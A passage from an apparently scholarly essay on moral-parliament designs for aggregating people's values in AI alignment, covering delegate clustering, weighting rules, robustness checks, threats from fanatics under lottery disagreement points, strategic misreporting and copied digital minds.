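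The three treatments of Rosa correspond to three rules for her inner parliament. If only the view with the most credence counts, she joins the outer parliament as a supporter of wilderness. If the inner delegates add up their scores for each option, her delegate has utilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Newberry and Ord describe maximising expected value across theories as a parliament of this kind, in which delegates score the options and may not make deals or vote strategically. If the inner parliament uses the Nash product, her delegate maximises (1 − w)^0.3 × w^0.7. Its logarithm is 0.3 ln(1 − w) + 0.7 ln w, so the outer sum contains the same terms as when the designer splits her weight.

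The alternative to two levels is to pool everyone's credences in one parliament of value types. The three people's credences total 2.3 in poverty relief and 0.7 in wilderness, so pooling again gives wilderness 0.23. The two designs therefore agree if both levels of the two-level design use the Nash product and each view measures its gains from the same disagreement point.

Under majority rule, a pooled parliament and a two-level parliament can choose opposite views. Suppose three people each have 60 percent credence in view A and 40 percent in view B, and two people are certain of B. In a two-level parliament with majority rule at both levels, three inner parliaments choose A and two choose B, so A wins. A pooled parliament adds up all five people's credences, so B wins with 3.2 of the 5 votes. Pooling helps views that many people take seriously but few put first. If each of 100 people has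 5 percent credence in a view, that view gets 5 percent of the votes in a pooled parliament but none in a two-level parliament where each person's favourite view decides their vote.

If the inner parliament passes on only its winning option, the outer parliament also loses information about second choices. Ivo's delegate would then ask for the park and Lena's for the museum, and neither delegate would know that the other person liked the library. Ecoffet and Lehman found a similar flaw in one of their voting methods. Each theory has a reason to put all its votes on its first choice, so an option that no theory ranks first can't win, even when it seems the best compromise. The inner parliament should therefore rank all the options and indicate how strongly it prefers each, which is harder than picking a winner.

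Pooling needs much less information, because the designer only has to know the total credence in each view, which Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking from a survey of stakeholders. But the totals don't record who holds which view. Ten people who value two causes equally produce the same totals as five supporters of one cause and five of the other. If all the money goes to one cause, each person in the first group has a utility of 0.5, while five people in the second have a utility of 0. A parliament meant to discover which view is right can pool, but one meant to treat people fairly has to distinguish these populations, so it needs the two-level design or something like it.

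### One person's possible selves

The inner delegates can be versions of the person instead of moral theories. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson propose a parliament of one person's extrapolated selves in response to the philosopher David Sobel's "too many voices" objection. A fully informed version of a person at 20 might give different advice from a fully informed version of the same person at 60. Choosing one version seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to make trade-offs.

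Muehlhauser and Williamson propose simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of these versions sit in a parliament, where they vote and trade. Muehlhauser and Williamson offer this as a way for an AI to learn roughly what the person values, and don't claim that the result defines what is good for the person. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew what their parliaments had decided.

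The inner level comes from the proposal, which cites a 2010 suggestion by Nick Tarleton for the outer one. Tarleton would extrapolate each individual's preferences completely before the extrapolated people negotiate over what the AI should do. The order matters because a person might reach different values by reflecting alone than by hearing other people's arguments while reflecting.

However, the designer still has to pick the selves. Muehlhauser and Williamson warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, a random selection could lead to a "vote by the mad". Even if the selves are all sane, the designer has to decide how to count them. Suppose a woman valued a life of action until she was 30 and a life of study from then until 60. If the designer takes one self from each year since she was 20, action has 10 delegates and study has 30. If the designer takes one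 self from each distinct outlook, they have one each. The choice changes the instructions given to her delegate in the outer parliament, but not her weight there.

The parliament's decisions may also affect which selves come to exist. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) discusses choices that people know will probably change their values, such as whether to become a parent. Delegates for the self who has children and the self who doesn't could both sit in the inner parliament, but only one will live with the result, so it isn't obvious that the other should have an equal say.

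A much more ordinary conflict between selves is the struggle for self-control, which the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1978 as a strategic game between a person's present and future selves, who have different preferences. *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) applies this to personal AI agents and argues that the basic difficulty is deciding which self a faithful agent should serve. Someone on a diet who keeps buying ice cream doesn't have a mixed profile in the way Rosa does. Combining the two selves' preferences would produce a delegate who favours a little ice cream, which neither self wants. If she would prefer on reflection to keep to the diet, extrapolating her volition is a better remedy than splitting her weight between delegates.

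### Different allies on different issues

People can also hold firm views that match different clusters on different questions. Suppose five people want low taxes and a motorway through a wetland, while another five want high taxes and no motorway. Tom wants low taxes and no motorway. The parliament decides each question by majority.

| Treatment of Tom | Taxes | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the first group | Low, 6 to 5 | Built, 6 to 5 |
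| Assigned to the second group | High, 6 to 5 | Not built, 6 to 5 |
| Vote split equally | Tied, 5.5 each | Tied, 5.5 each |
| His own delegate | Low, 6 to 5 | Not built, 6 to 5 |

Assigning Tom to either group makes him vote against his own view on one question. Splitting his vote is worse in a way, since the two halves cancel out and he has no effect on either question. Tom has made up his mind on both questions, so a split vote doesn't reflect his views.

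The designer could instead cluster people separately for each issue and give Tom two labels. This works if the parliament will never trade one issue for another. But if Tom would accept high taxes to save the wetland, his own delegate could make that exchange for him, while neither a tax delegate nor a wetland delegate could.

A fixed label also hides how values change with the situation. Tzeng and Dignum note that a person can hold values with opposing motivations at once, and that the importance of each varies with context and over time. Their example is an employee who values transparency but follows a manager's instruction to withhold information from a client during negotiations. An algorithm given only this episode might group the employee with people who care little about transparency, though people often return to their values after a short-term compromise. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale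 found that many people distinguished what AI should do "by default" from what it should do "if requested". Someone who wants a formal tone by default and a friendly one on request could end up in either of two opposed clusters, depending on how the question was worded.

### Soft cluster membership

Some clustering methods give each person a degree of membership in every cluster. Such a method might place Rosa 70 percent in the wilderness cluster and 30 percent in the poverty relief cluster, and the designer could use these figures to split her weight. But the percentages can mean different things, depending on the method.

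Many statistical models assume that each person belongs to exactly one cluster, and the percentage given for a cluster is the probability that the person belongs to it. Suppose members of cluster A agree with 80 percent of the statements in a survey and members of B with 20 percent. The clusters are equally large, and answers are independent once the cluster is known. Each agreement then multiplies the odds of A by 4, and each disagreement divides them by 4. Someone who agrees with 3 statements out of 5 has odds of 4 to 1 of being in A, or a probability of 80 percent. If she agrees with 6 out of 10, the probability is 94 percent. With 30 out of 50, the odds are about a million to one in favor of A.

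Yet she has agreed with 60 percent of the statements all along, which is typical of neither cluster. More data makes the model more certain of a label that doesn't fit her. A mixed-membership model avoids this by letting one person's answers come from different clusters. It would estimate that two thirds of her answers follow A's pattern and one third B's, because 2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 20 = 60. As she answers more questions, this estimate stabilizes instead of moving toward all A or all B.

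Splitting weights by probability is still useful if each person belongs to one type or the other and a short survey leaves the designer unsure which. If 100 people each have an 80 percent probability of belonging to A, about 80 of them should belong to it, so the split gives the blocs roughly the right total weights. The split doesn't show how any of these people would trade one value for another.

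Other methods calculate membership from distances. Suppose someone is 1 unit from the centre of cluster A and 2 units from the centre of cluster B. If membership is proportional to 1 over the distance, A gets two thirds of her weight, and if it is proportional to 1 over the squared distance, A gets 80 percent. Someone 10 and 20 units away gets the same percentages, although she resembles neither cluster. Because the percentages must add up to 100, they don't show when a person's values are missing from the list of clusters. A designer should check the distances before giving such a person's weight to delegates who would pursue little of what she wants.

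### Describing individuals instead of labelling them

Personal delegates are practical only if a designer can learn each person's values from a reasonable amount of data. Researchers have recently compared methods for this by testing how well each predicts people's judgements, mostly about offensive text, political questions and chatbot replies.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used one language model to write a short description of a person's values from some of that person's ratings. A second model used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much a profile improved the predictions over knowing nothing about the person. On the four largest of their six datasets, the profiles gave over 70 percent of the improvement that came from showing the second model the person's own ratings. Those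 ratings left much of the differences between people unexplained, so this figure is not the share of those differences that the profiles explained.

The profiles predicted ratings better than a person's combined demographics on four of the five datasets that recorded them. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' political opinions, where party and ideology are naturally good predictors. Profiles and demographics together generally worked best.

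Sorensen and colleagues also tested clusters whose members share a single profile. Two clusters kept 60 percent of the usable information about people on a dataset of judgements about harmful chatbot conversations, and 51 percent on OpinionQA. Eight clusters did about as well as individual profiles on both datasets. This is good evidence for value groups on a narrow subject. The two clusters in the chatbot data differed mainly in how easily their members took offence, and they cut across demographic groups. In OpinionQA, one of the clusters consisted almost entirely of conservatives.

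Clusters kept less on the other two large datasets, one on hate speech and one called ValuePrism, though still at least 20 percent. ValuePrism is weaker evidence about people because the researchers treated each value, right or duty in it as a separate rater. They also assigned every rater to exactly one cluster, so the results don't show how much a mixture of two clusters would have improved predictions for people like Rosa.

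Other studies also find that demographic labels are a poor substitute for a person's own answers, but they differ on how much the labels help. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) finds no relevant association between people's backgrounds and their judgements of texts. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts on social norms from what they had revealed about themselves. Demographic facts were more useful than any other kind of self-disclosure, but less useful than five of the user's comments on similar matters. Giving the model many or all of the user's posts made its predictions worse. These results fit the idea that people's values show up differently on different subjects, though the irrelevant text may simply have made prediction harder.

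*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reviews several studies in which modelling each person's labels directly worked better than combining them by majority vote. In one of them, a few answers per person on highly controversial items were enough to beat a general model by a significant margin. For a parliament, this suggests asking everyone a few questions on which people disagree sharply, rather than many on which nearly everyone agrees.

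Predicting a person's views is easier than representing them, however. A model can predict that Rosa will object to a quarry without knowing how much poverty relief would make up for it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their own profiles, which would help correct wrong guesses, but they leave for future work how well a model handles conflicting values within one profile. A profile stating that Rosa cares about both wilderness and poverty relief would be accurate, but her delegate couldn't bargain from it alone. The designer would also have to offer her pairs of budgets, such as one unit for wilderness against two or three for poverty relief, to find where her choice changes.

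## Testing a list of delegates

Even after a designer has chosen a unit, a set of weights and a rule for combining members' values, and has sorted the population, the resulting list of delegates can produce decisions that nobody would defend. The designer can find many faults by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the decision changes. Other faults appear only when some people want to hurt their neighbours or lie about what they want, so the designer has to test those cases too.

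### Six checks

| Check | What the designer does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate a delegate | Lists the same delegate twice without adding any people | That delegate's side gains influence |
| Split a bloc | Gives a bloc's members two delegates instead of one | The members' total share changes |
| Merge two blocs | Gives two blocs a single delegate | Their total share changes, or one of their causes loses everything |
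| Change the number of clusters | Reruns the clustering with one more and one fewer | The decision changes although nobody's answers have |
| Move borderline people | Reassigns people who are almost equally close to two clusters | A few moves swing a large part of the budget |
| Compare with separate delegates | Works out what each person would get with a delegate of their own | Some people get much less than that |

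The duplication check is closely related to a problem in voting theory involving near-identical options, called clones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, until someone argues that the Chinese restaurant's two floors are separate options. If 60 of 100 diners want Chinese food and divide evenly between the floors, the Indian restaurant wins a simple vote with 40 votes against 30 for each floor. Cloning an option can therefore hurt its supporters by splitting their votes, whereas cloning a delegate helps its supporters by giving them more votes.

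*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes a fix for a similar weakness in reward models, whose scores can shift when the data contain near-copies of a reply. The fix gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others. In an experiment with answers to a single prompt, where language models stood in for human judges, near-copies changed the standard model's scores much more than the fixed model's.

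A designer could apply the same repair to delegates. If poverty relief has one delegate for urban relief and one for rural relief, each would count for half, which cancels the advantage of having two. This is right if delegates represent views, because a second delegate for the same view should add no influence. But if they represent persons, the repair would leave each of the four supporters of poverty relief with a quarter of a vote. A second person with the same values should add influence, and only a duplicate entry for the same person should not. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as a failure before running the check.

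The four cause blocs fail the split check if they have equal weights, because dividing poverty relief in two raises its share of the budget from 25 to 40 percent and cuts the share of each other cause to 20 percent. If poverty relief has n delegates, it gets n/(n + 3) of the budget, so splitting it into 27 kinds would give it 90 percent. The list passes if the blocs are weighted by size.

Merging delegates can reveal two separate faults. Suppose wilderness and sacred sites share a delegate who pursues the mean of their four supporters' utilities. With weights by size, the pair's total stays at 0.4, but all of it goes to wilderness. With equal weights, the total also falls from 0.5 to 0.33, which is the joint-bargaining paradox again. When utilities are linear in money, a change in the total indicates a fault in the weights. If only the division changes, the fault is in the rule for combining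 members' values.

Changing the number of clusters can split some blocs and merge others in ways the designer didn't choose. If blocs are weighted by size and each uses the mean of its members' views, going from three clusters to four can separate disease research from poverty relief and raise disease research's share from 0 to 0.2. A designer who finds this should publish the range of results, or change the rule inside the blocs until the range narrows, rather than pick the number of clusters that gives the most agreeable answer.

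To test how much the placement of borderline people matters, imagine a population of 100 in which one bloc has 41 members, 21 who support a museum and 20 who support a theatre. Its delegate uses the arithmetic mean, so the museum gets 0.41 of the budget and the theatre gets nothing. Now suppose two of the museum's supporters turn out to fit slightly better in another bloc, where they are too few to affect its choice. The theatre then gets 0.39 and the museum gets nothing. A designer should worry about any list in which reassigning two people changes the outcome this much. If the delegates used geometric means and were weighted by bloc size, moving the two people would change nothing.

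The last check matters most if the parliament is meant to treat people fairly. Under the list with a welfare bloc that uses the mean, the ten people's total utility is 3.4, compared with 3.0 under separate delegates, so an average would make the list look like an improvement. But while the supporters of poverty relief get 150 percent of what their own delegates would have won and four people get 100 percent, the two supporters of disease research get 0 percent. Each percentage compares two gains for the same person, so the designer doesn't need a common unit of utility.

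The check requires individual records. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data from two people about two options, no method can always recover their average reward from how often each option is chosen overall. Suppose one person values A above B by 5 units and the other values B above A by 1. In the usual model, the first chooses A about 99 percent of the time and the second about 27 percent, for a combined 63 percent. If the first person's gap were 50 units instead of 5, that person would choose A practically every time and the combined figure would still be about 63 percent, but the average gap would have risen from 2 to 24.5.

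A designer who can't record everyone's values in detail could run the comparison on a sample, but the sample may miss small groups. If 1 percent of people lose everything under the list, a random sample of 200 has about a 13 percent chance of including none of them.

### Groups too small for a seat

Newberry and Ord describe a parliament of 100 seats, one for each percentage point. A group with 0.4 percent of the total is due two fifths of a seat. Newberry and Ord admit it isn't clear what a fraction of a delegate would look like, and they suggest increasing the number of seats until each group is due a whole number. If three groups have 66.4, 33.2 and 0.4 percent, a parliament of 250 can give them 166, 83 and 1 seats.

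If the delegates represent one person's credences, adding seats until every share is a whole number only makes the imaginary parliament larger. If they represent a population, the number of seats that always works is the number of people, so the method can lead back to one delegate per person. Rounding to the nearest seat would keep the parliament small, but in a chamber of 100, a group with 0.4 percent of the population would get no seat while a group with 0.6 percent would get one.

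The difficulty comes from using whole seats. An exponent in the Nash formula can be 0.004, and a proportional chances vote can give an option a 0.4 percent chance. Even then, a designer may want a minimum size, because a cluster of three respondents could easily be a survey error. Suppose a population has two groups with 30 percent of the people each and ten groups with 4 percent each, all with different causes. The budget shares would be:

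| Rule | Each large group | Each small group |
|---|---|---|
| Weights by size, no minimum | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Weights by size, minimum of 5 percent | 0.50 | 0 |
| Equal weights, no minimum | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The minimum group size excludes 40 percent of the population, although each excluded group is small. Equal weights give each member of a small group 7.5 times the weight of someone in a large one. A better option is to put the ten small groups in one bloc with a weight of 40 percent, provided that its delegate uses the geometric mean. Each cause then keeps its 4 percent. If the delegate used the arithmetic mean, a cause with one more supporter than the others could get the full 40 percent.

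### Changing the disagreement point

The checks so far keep the disagreement point fixed. One of the researchers behind Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool reported that its Nash results were very sensitive to the choice of disagreement point, and that real bargains could be rare under plausible choices. The team first assumed that without a deal, each worldview would spend its own share of the budget. There was often a project that suited each worldview well, so every worldview preferred its share to any compromise. Measuring gains from a neutral zero instead produced compromises, but many of the worldviews would have preferred their own shares.

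The researcher illustrated the effect with two worldviews, one in which everyone's suffering matters and another in which only the holder's own locality matters. Measured from the present course of events, option A is worth 2 to the first and 10 to the second, while option B is worth 4 and 6, so B has the larger product, 24 to 20. Measured from the worst possible outcome, the values become 10,002 and 12 for A, and 10,004 and 8 for B, so A has the larger product, about 120,000 to 80,000. The first worldview's values for the two options now differ by only 0.02 percent, so the second worldview's values determine the result.

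A delegate who is content with the disagreement point has little reason to concede. For example, if the disagreement point is that there will be no future, anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring new people into existence, would be hard to bargain with. The disagreement point can also depend on the list of delegates. If each delegate gets an equal share of the budget when bargaining fails, splitting a bloc into two delegates gives its members a second share, even if the designer has corrected their weights. The split and merge checks are therefore worth repeating for every disagreement point under consideration.

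### Delegates who want others harmed

Bostrom's delegates negotiate as though a randomly chosen delegate will get its way if they reach no deal. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal), Thomas Cederborg (2023) showed how dangerous this random-dictator disagreement point could be if the delegates represent people. Cederborg assumes that every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, and that the parliament holds a single vote on what AI to build next. In this scenario, a tiny number of fanatics think everyone else is a heretic and sincerely want the AI to hurt them as much as possible, rather than bluffing to get a better deal.

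The fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless the others offer them something. The other delegates believe that each of those votes has a small chance of deciding the outcome. If the maximum punishment is bad enough, they will prefer the certainty of a lesser one, and most of them will agree to vote for it. The lesser punishment then wins, even though the parliament actually counts votes in the ordinary way. That punishment could still be horrific, because the argument requires only that a clever AI could think of something far worse. A reviewer of Cederborg's post added that the problem doesn't depend on such extremes, and that one sadist among five people sharing a cake could also cause a bad result.

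Yudkowsky quantified the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose 1 percent of people would create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. For the other 99 percent, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. Yudkowsky writes that the fanatics "can steal the entire future", because the others would do better to let them use all the world's resources as they like, provided that they harm nobody.

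He agreed with Cederborg that this is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition, and that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't attempt it anyway.

Yudkowsky's calculation gives the most that the others would concede, while the bargaining rule determines how much of this the fanatics get. To find what the Nash solution would give them, suppose that they value Hell at 1, control of all resources for harmless purposes at 0.5, and Heaven at 0. Let x be the share of resources they receive, so the others' utility is 1 − x. With 100 people and one delegate each, the delegates

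maximise 99 ln(1.01 − x) + ln(0.5x − 0.01).

Setting the slopes equal gives 99/(1.01 − x) = 1/(x − 0.02), so x is about 0.03. The fanatics get three times their share of the population, which is unfair, but they get far less than the entire future. But if Hell were about 10,000 times as bad as Heaven is good, the same formula would give them everything.

The way the designer groups people can matter as much as how bad Hell is:

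| How the fanatics are represented | Chance that they dictate | Others' expected utility without a deal | Fanatics' share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One delegate per person | 1% | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Their own bloc, weighted by size | 1% | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Their own bloc, one of ten with equal weights | 10% | −9.1 | 1 |
| Averaged into a bloc of ten people, weighted by size | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Weighting blocs by size does not change the threat. If the fanatics instead have one of ten equally weighted blocs, their chance of dictating rises from 1 to 10 percent, and the Nash solution gives them all the resources. The others would even accept some punishment as well, because their expected utility without a deal is −9.1. A designer might create this bloc by accident, because a clustering method with enough clusters may separate people with such unusual values from everyone else.

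Averaging can remove the threat. In the last row, the lottery picks a delegate instead of a person, and the one fanatic shares a delegate with nine people who dread Hell. The bloc's mean utility is −89.9 for Hell and 0.9 for Heaven, so the delegate would choose Heaven if it won the lottery. But the mean depends on the units members use to report their utilities. If the fanatic reported that Hell was worth 1,000 to him, Hell's mean would be 10, and the delegate, with its 10 percent chance of winning, would choose Hell. With a geometric mean and a lottery that still picks individual people, the threat is the same as with separate delegates.

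In a later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that the lottery is much safer in its original setting, where the delegates represent one person's moral theories. It would be surprising if one person gave credence to a moral theory that favored hurting another of their theories, but among billions of people some are certain to want to hurt others. However, a theory can be dangerous without targeting another theory. If one theory holds that sinners deserve torment, a utilitarian delegate would concede a great deal to prevent people from being tormented. A parliament of views is therefore safe only if nobody gives much credence to such theories.

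### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to replace the lottery with a fixed outcome. If everyone gets 0 without a deal, the Nash solution gives the fanatics 0.01 of the resources when they have their own delegates and 0.1 when they have one of ten equally weighted blocs. They keep the influence their weight gives them but gain nothing from wanting to do harm.

Cederborg discusses two other changes. One is to drop the lottery and let a majority decide. Then if 51 percent of people agreed about everything and had even a slight preference for hurting the rest, they would get their way. This objection is strong against majority rule but weaker against the Nash solution, because there the other 49 percent could refuse any deal that left them below the disagreement point.

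The other change keeps the lottery but allows only options that leave nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. Cederborg replies that in a large population, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, makes somebody worse off, so no option would qualify. One commenter disagreed, giving an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each and a machine can make twenty more. The fanatic dislikes a heretic getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself. If he gets eleven of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains the equivalent of 11 − 9 = 2 cakes, and everyone is better off.

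Cederborg answered with the example of a man who thinks it wrong for the world's fate to depend on an AI that leaves heretics unpunished, and whom no other benefit would win over. If even one heretic refused to be punished, no AI would be acceptable to both of them. The commenter thought that such people might change their minds under extrapolation, but Cederborg pointed out that two who didn't would be enough to prevent agreement. The Nash solution has the same problem with separate delegates, because it requires everyone to gain. Averaging the man into a large bloc would remove his veto, but also the vetoes of people with better reasons.

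Cederborg's own remedy restricts which preferences count. The AI would take a preference about any person into account only if it shows concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI doing so. In the thought experiment, the heretics wouldn't approve of counting the fanatics' wish to hurt them, so the threat disappears.

The rule has to treat each person separately, at least for this purpose, because a bloc's average doesn't show whom each preference is about or whether that person would approve. It is also hard to apply. A victim's wish that Steve return stolen money is a preference about Steve that he might well not approve of. The fanatics could also say that they care about the character of the AI, and that an AI that spares heretics is a bad one. Cederborg thinks a safe design must give people this kind of influence over preferences about themselves, but that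 this is far from sufficient.

Other commenters doubted that the threat was serious. They argued that people who advocate eternal torture may be confused and change their minds on reflection, and that those who wouldn't are presumably rare. Some also suggested that minds designed for happiness might be able to feel as much pleasure as pain. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery would be worth 0.98 to the others, so 1 percent of people could extract very little. Cederborg replied that even in a population with no religious fanatics, a lottery gives the largest bonus to whoever most wants to hurt others. This makes the lottery a poor choice even if the worst cases are unlikely, since a designer can start from a different disagreement point.

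### Gaming the list

Newberry and Ord point out that most voting systems give voters reasons to misrepresent their preferences. Real people may do so once they learn how the parliament sorts and weights them.

If blocs have equal weights, people can gain influence by inventing a group. Supporters of poverty relief could agree that half of them will give unusual answers to survey questions they don't care about. If the clustering method then splits them into two blocs, their cause gains as it did in the split check. Weighting blocs by size removes this incentive but creates one to register fake people. A supporter of disease research who registers twice would raise that cause's share from 2/10 to 3/11.

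*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* discusses false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can benefit from taking part more than once. Equal weights for a fixed list of causes have this property, because extra members don't add to a bloc's weight. But if the designer draws the list from data, enough false names can create a new bloc. Rules between equal weight per person and equal weight per group, such as square-root weights, reward both false names and false groups. The designer therefore has to judge which kind of fraud will be easier to prevent. Checking that each participant is a different person is difficult, but there are established ways to do it. Checking that a group's values are really distinct is much harder, since its members can always claim to disagree about something.

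People can also lie to get into a more favourable bloc. Suppose each bloc uses the mean and is weighted by size. If the two supporters of disease research are in a bloc with the four supporters of poverty relief, disease research gets nothing. If they feign enough interest in sacred sites to share a bloc with its one supporter instead, they outnumber him, and disease research gets the bloc's whole 0.3, more than the 0.2 it would get if they had their own delegates. They need to lie only in the survey that sorts people into blocs. They can tell the truth when the designer later asks how much they value each cause. With the geometric mean, disease research gets 0.2 in either bloc, so the lie gains them nothing.

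If a bloc uses the mean of its members' utilities, members can exaggerate theirs. Cederborg shows that one possible precaution, rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance (a measure of how widely they are spread), can make this problem worse. In his example, Bob gives the highest score to one option and the lowest to all the others. With a million options, the rescaling puts Bob's favourite about 1,000 units above everything else. For someone who rates half the options as best and half as worst, the gap is 2 units, so Bob can outvote nearly 500 such people. His advantage grows with the square root of the number of options, and a powerful AI would have so many options that Bob could outvote billions of people.

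Anyone who understood the method could pretend to be Bob. Giving everyone's utilities the same range would remove this particular advantage, because Bob's gap would be no larger than anyone else's. A designer can look for such weaknesses by changing one person's answers in every way the survey allows and recording how much that person's true utility rises. If a false answer gains someone much more than an honest one, people will eventually find it.

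### Copied people

Giving each person one delegate is easy to defend as long as people are hard to create. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider minds that run on computers and could matter morally as people do. Their number could grow exponentially until hardware or something else ran short, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Suppose the supporter of sacred sites, one of the ten people sharing a budget, is a digital mind that can double its numbers daily. After four days there would be 16 copies and nine other people, so with one delegate each, sacred sites would get 64 percent of the budget instead of 10 percent.

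Maintaining copies might also take little energy. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a case in which the energy that supports one human for a month would support ten digital minds for a year. Someone who wanted more votes could then maintain 120 digital voters on the energy that supports one human. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

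They tentatively suggest that the law might weaken the incentive to mass-produce copies illegally by limiting the copies' political power, even if the copies have the same moral status as similar minds. They also suggest preferring to create minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population, so that the number of votes the new minds had would matter less.

A designer could instead make copies share the weight of their original, as in the proposal for one vote per original human. That works for uploaded people, but a digital mind that didn't begin as a human has no original to share a vote with. Shulman and Bostrom also note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Even if 16 copies agree about sacred sites, each could have its own interest in continuing to run. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic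 pressure to delete outdated minds in favor of newer ones, and a shared delegate might trade one copy's existence for a larger budget.

Counting value systems instead of minds would remove the reward for making exact copies, but someone could still make 16 minds with slightly different values and claim 16 delegates. The designer would also need a rule for which systems qualify. Shulman and Bostrom point out that methods that give every agent's preferences an equal say may give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Setting weights by bargaining power would avoid that, but in their view it comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to those who want to help the vulnerable.
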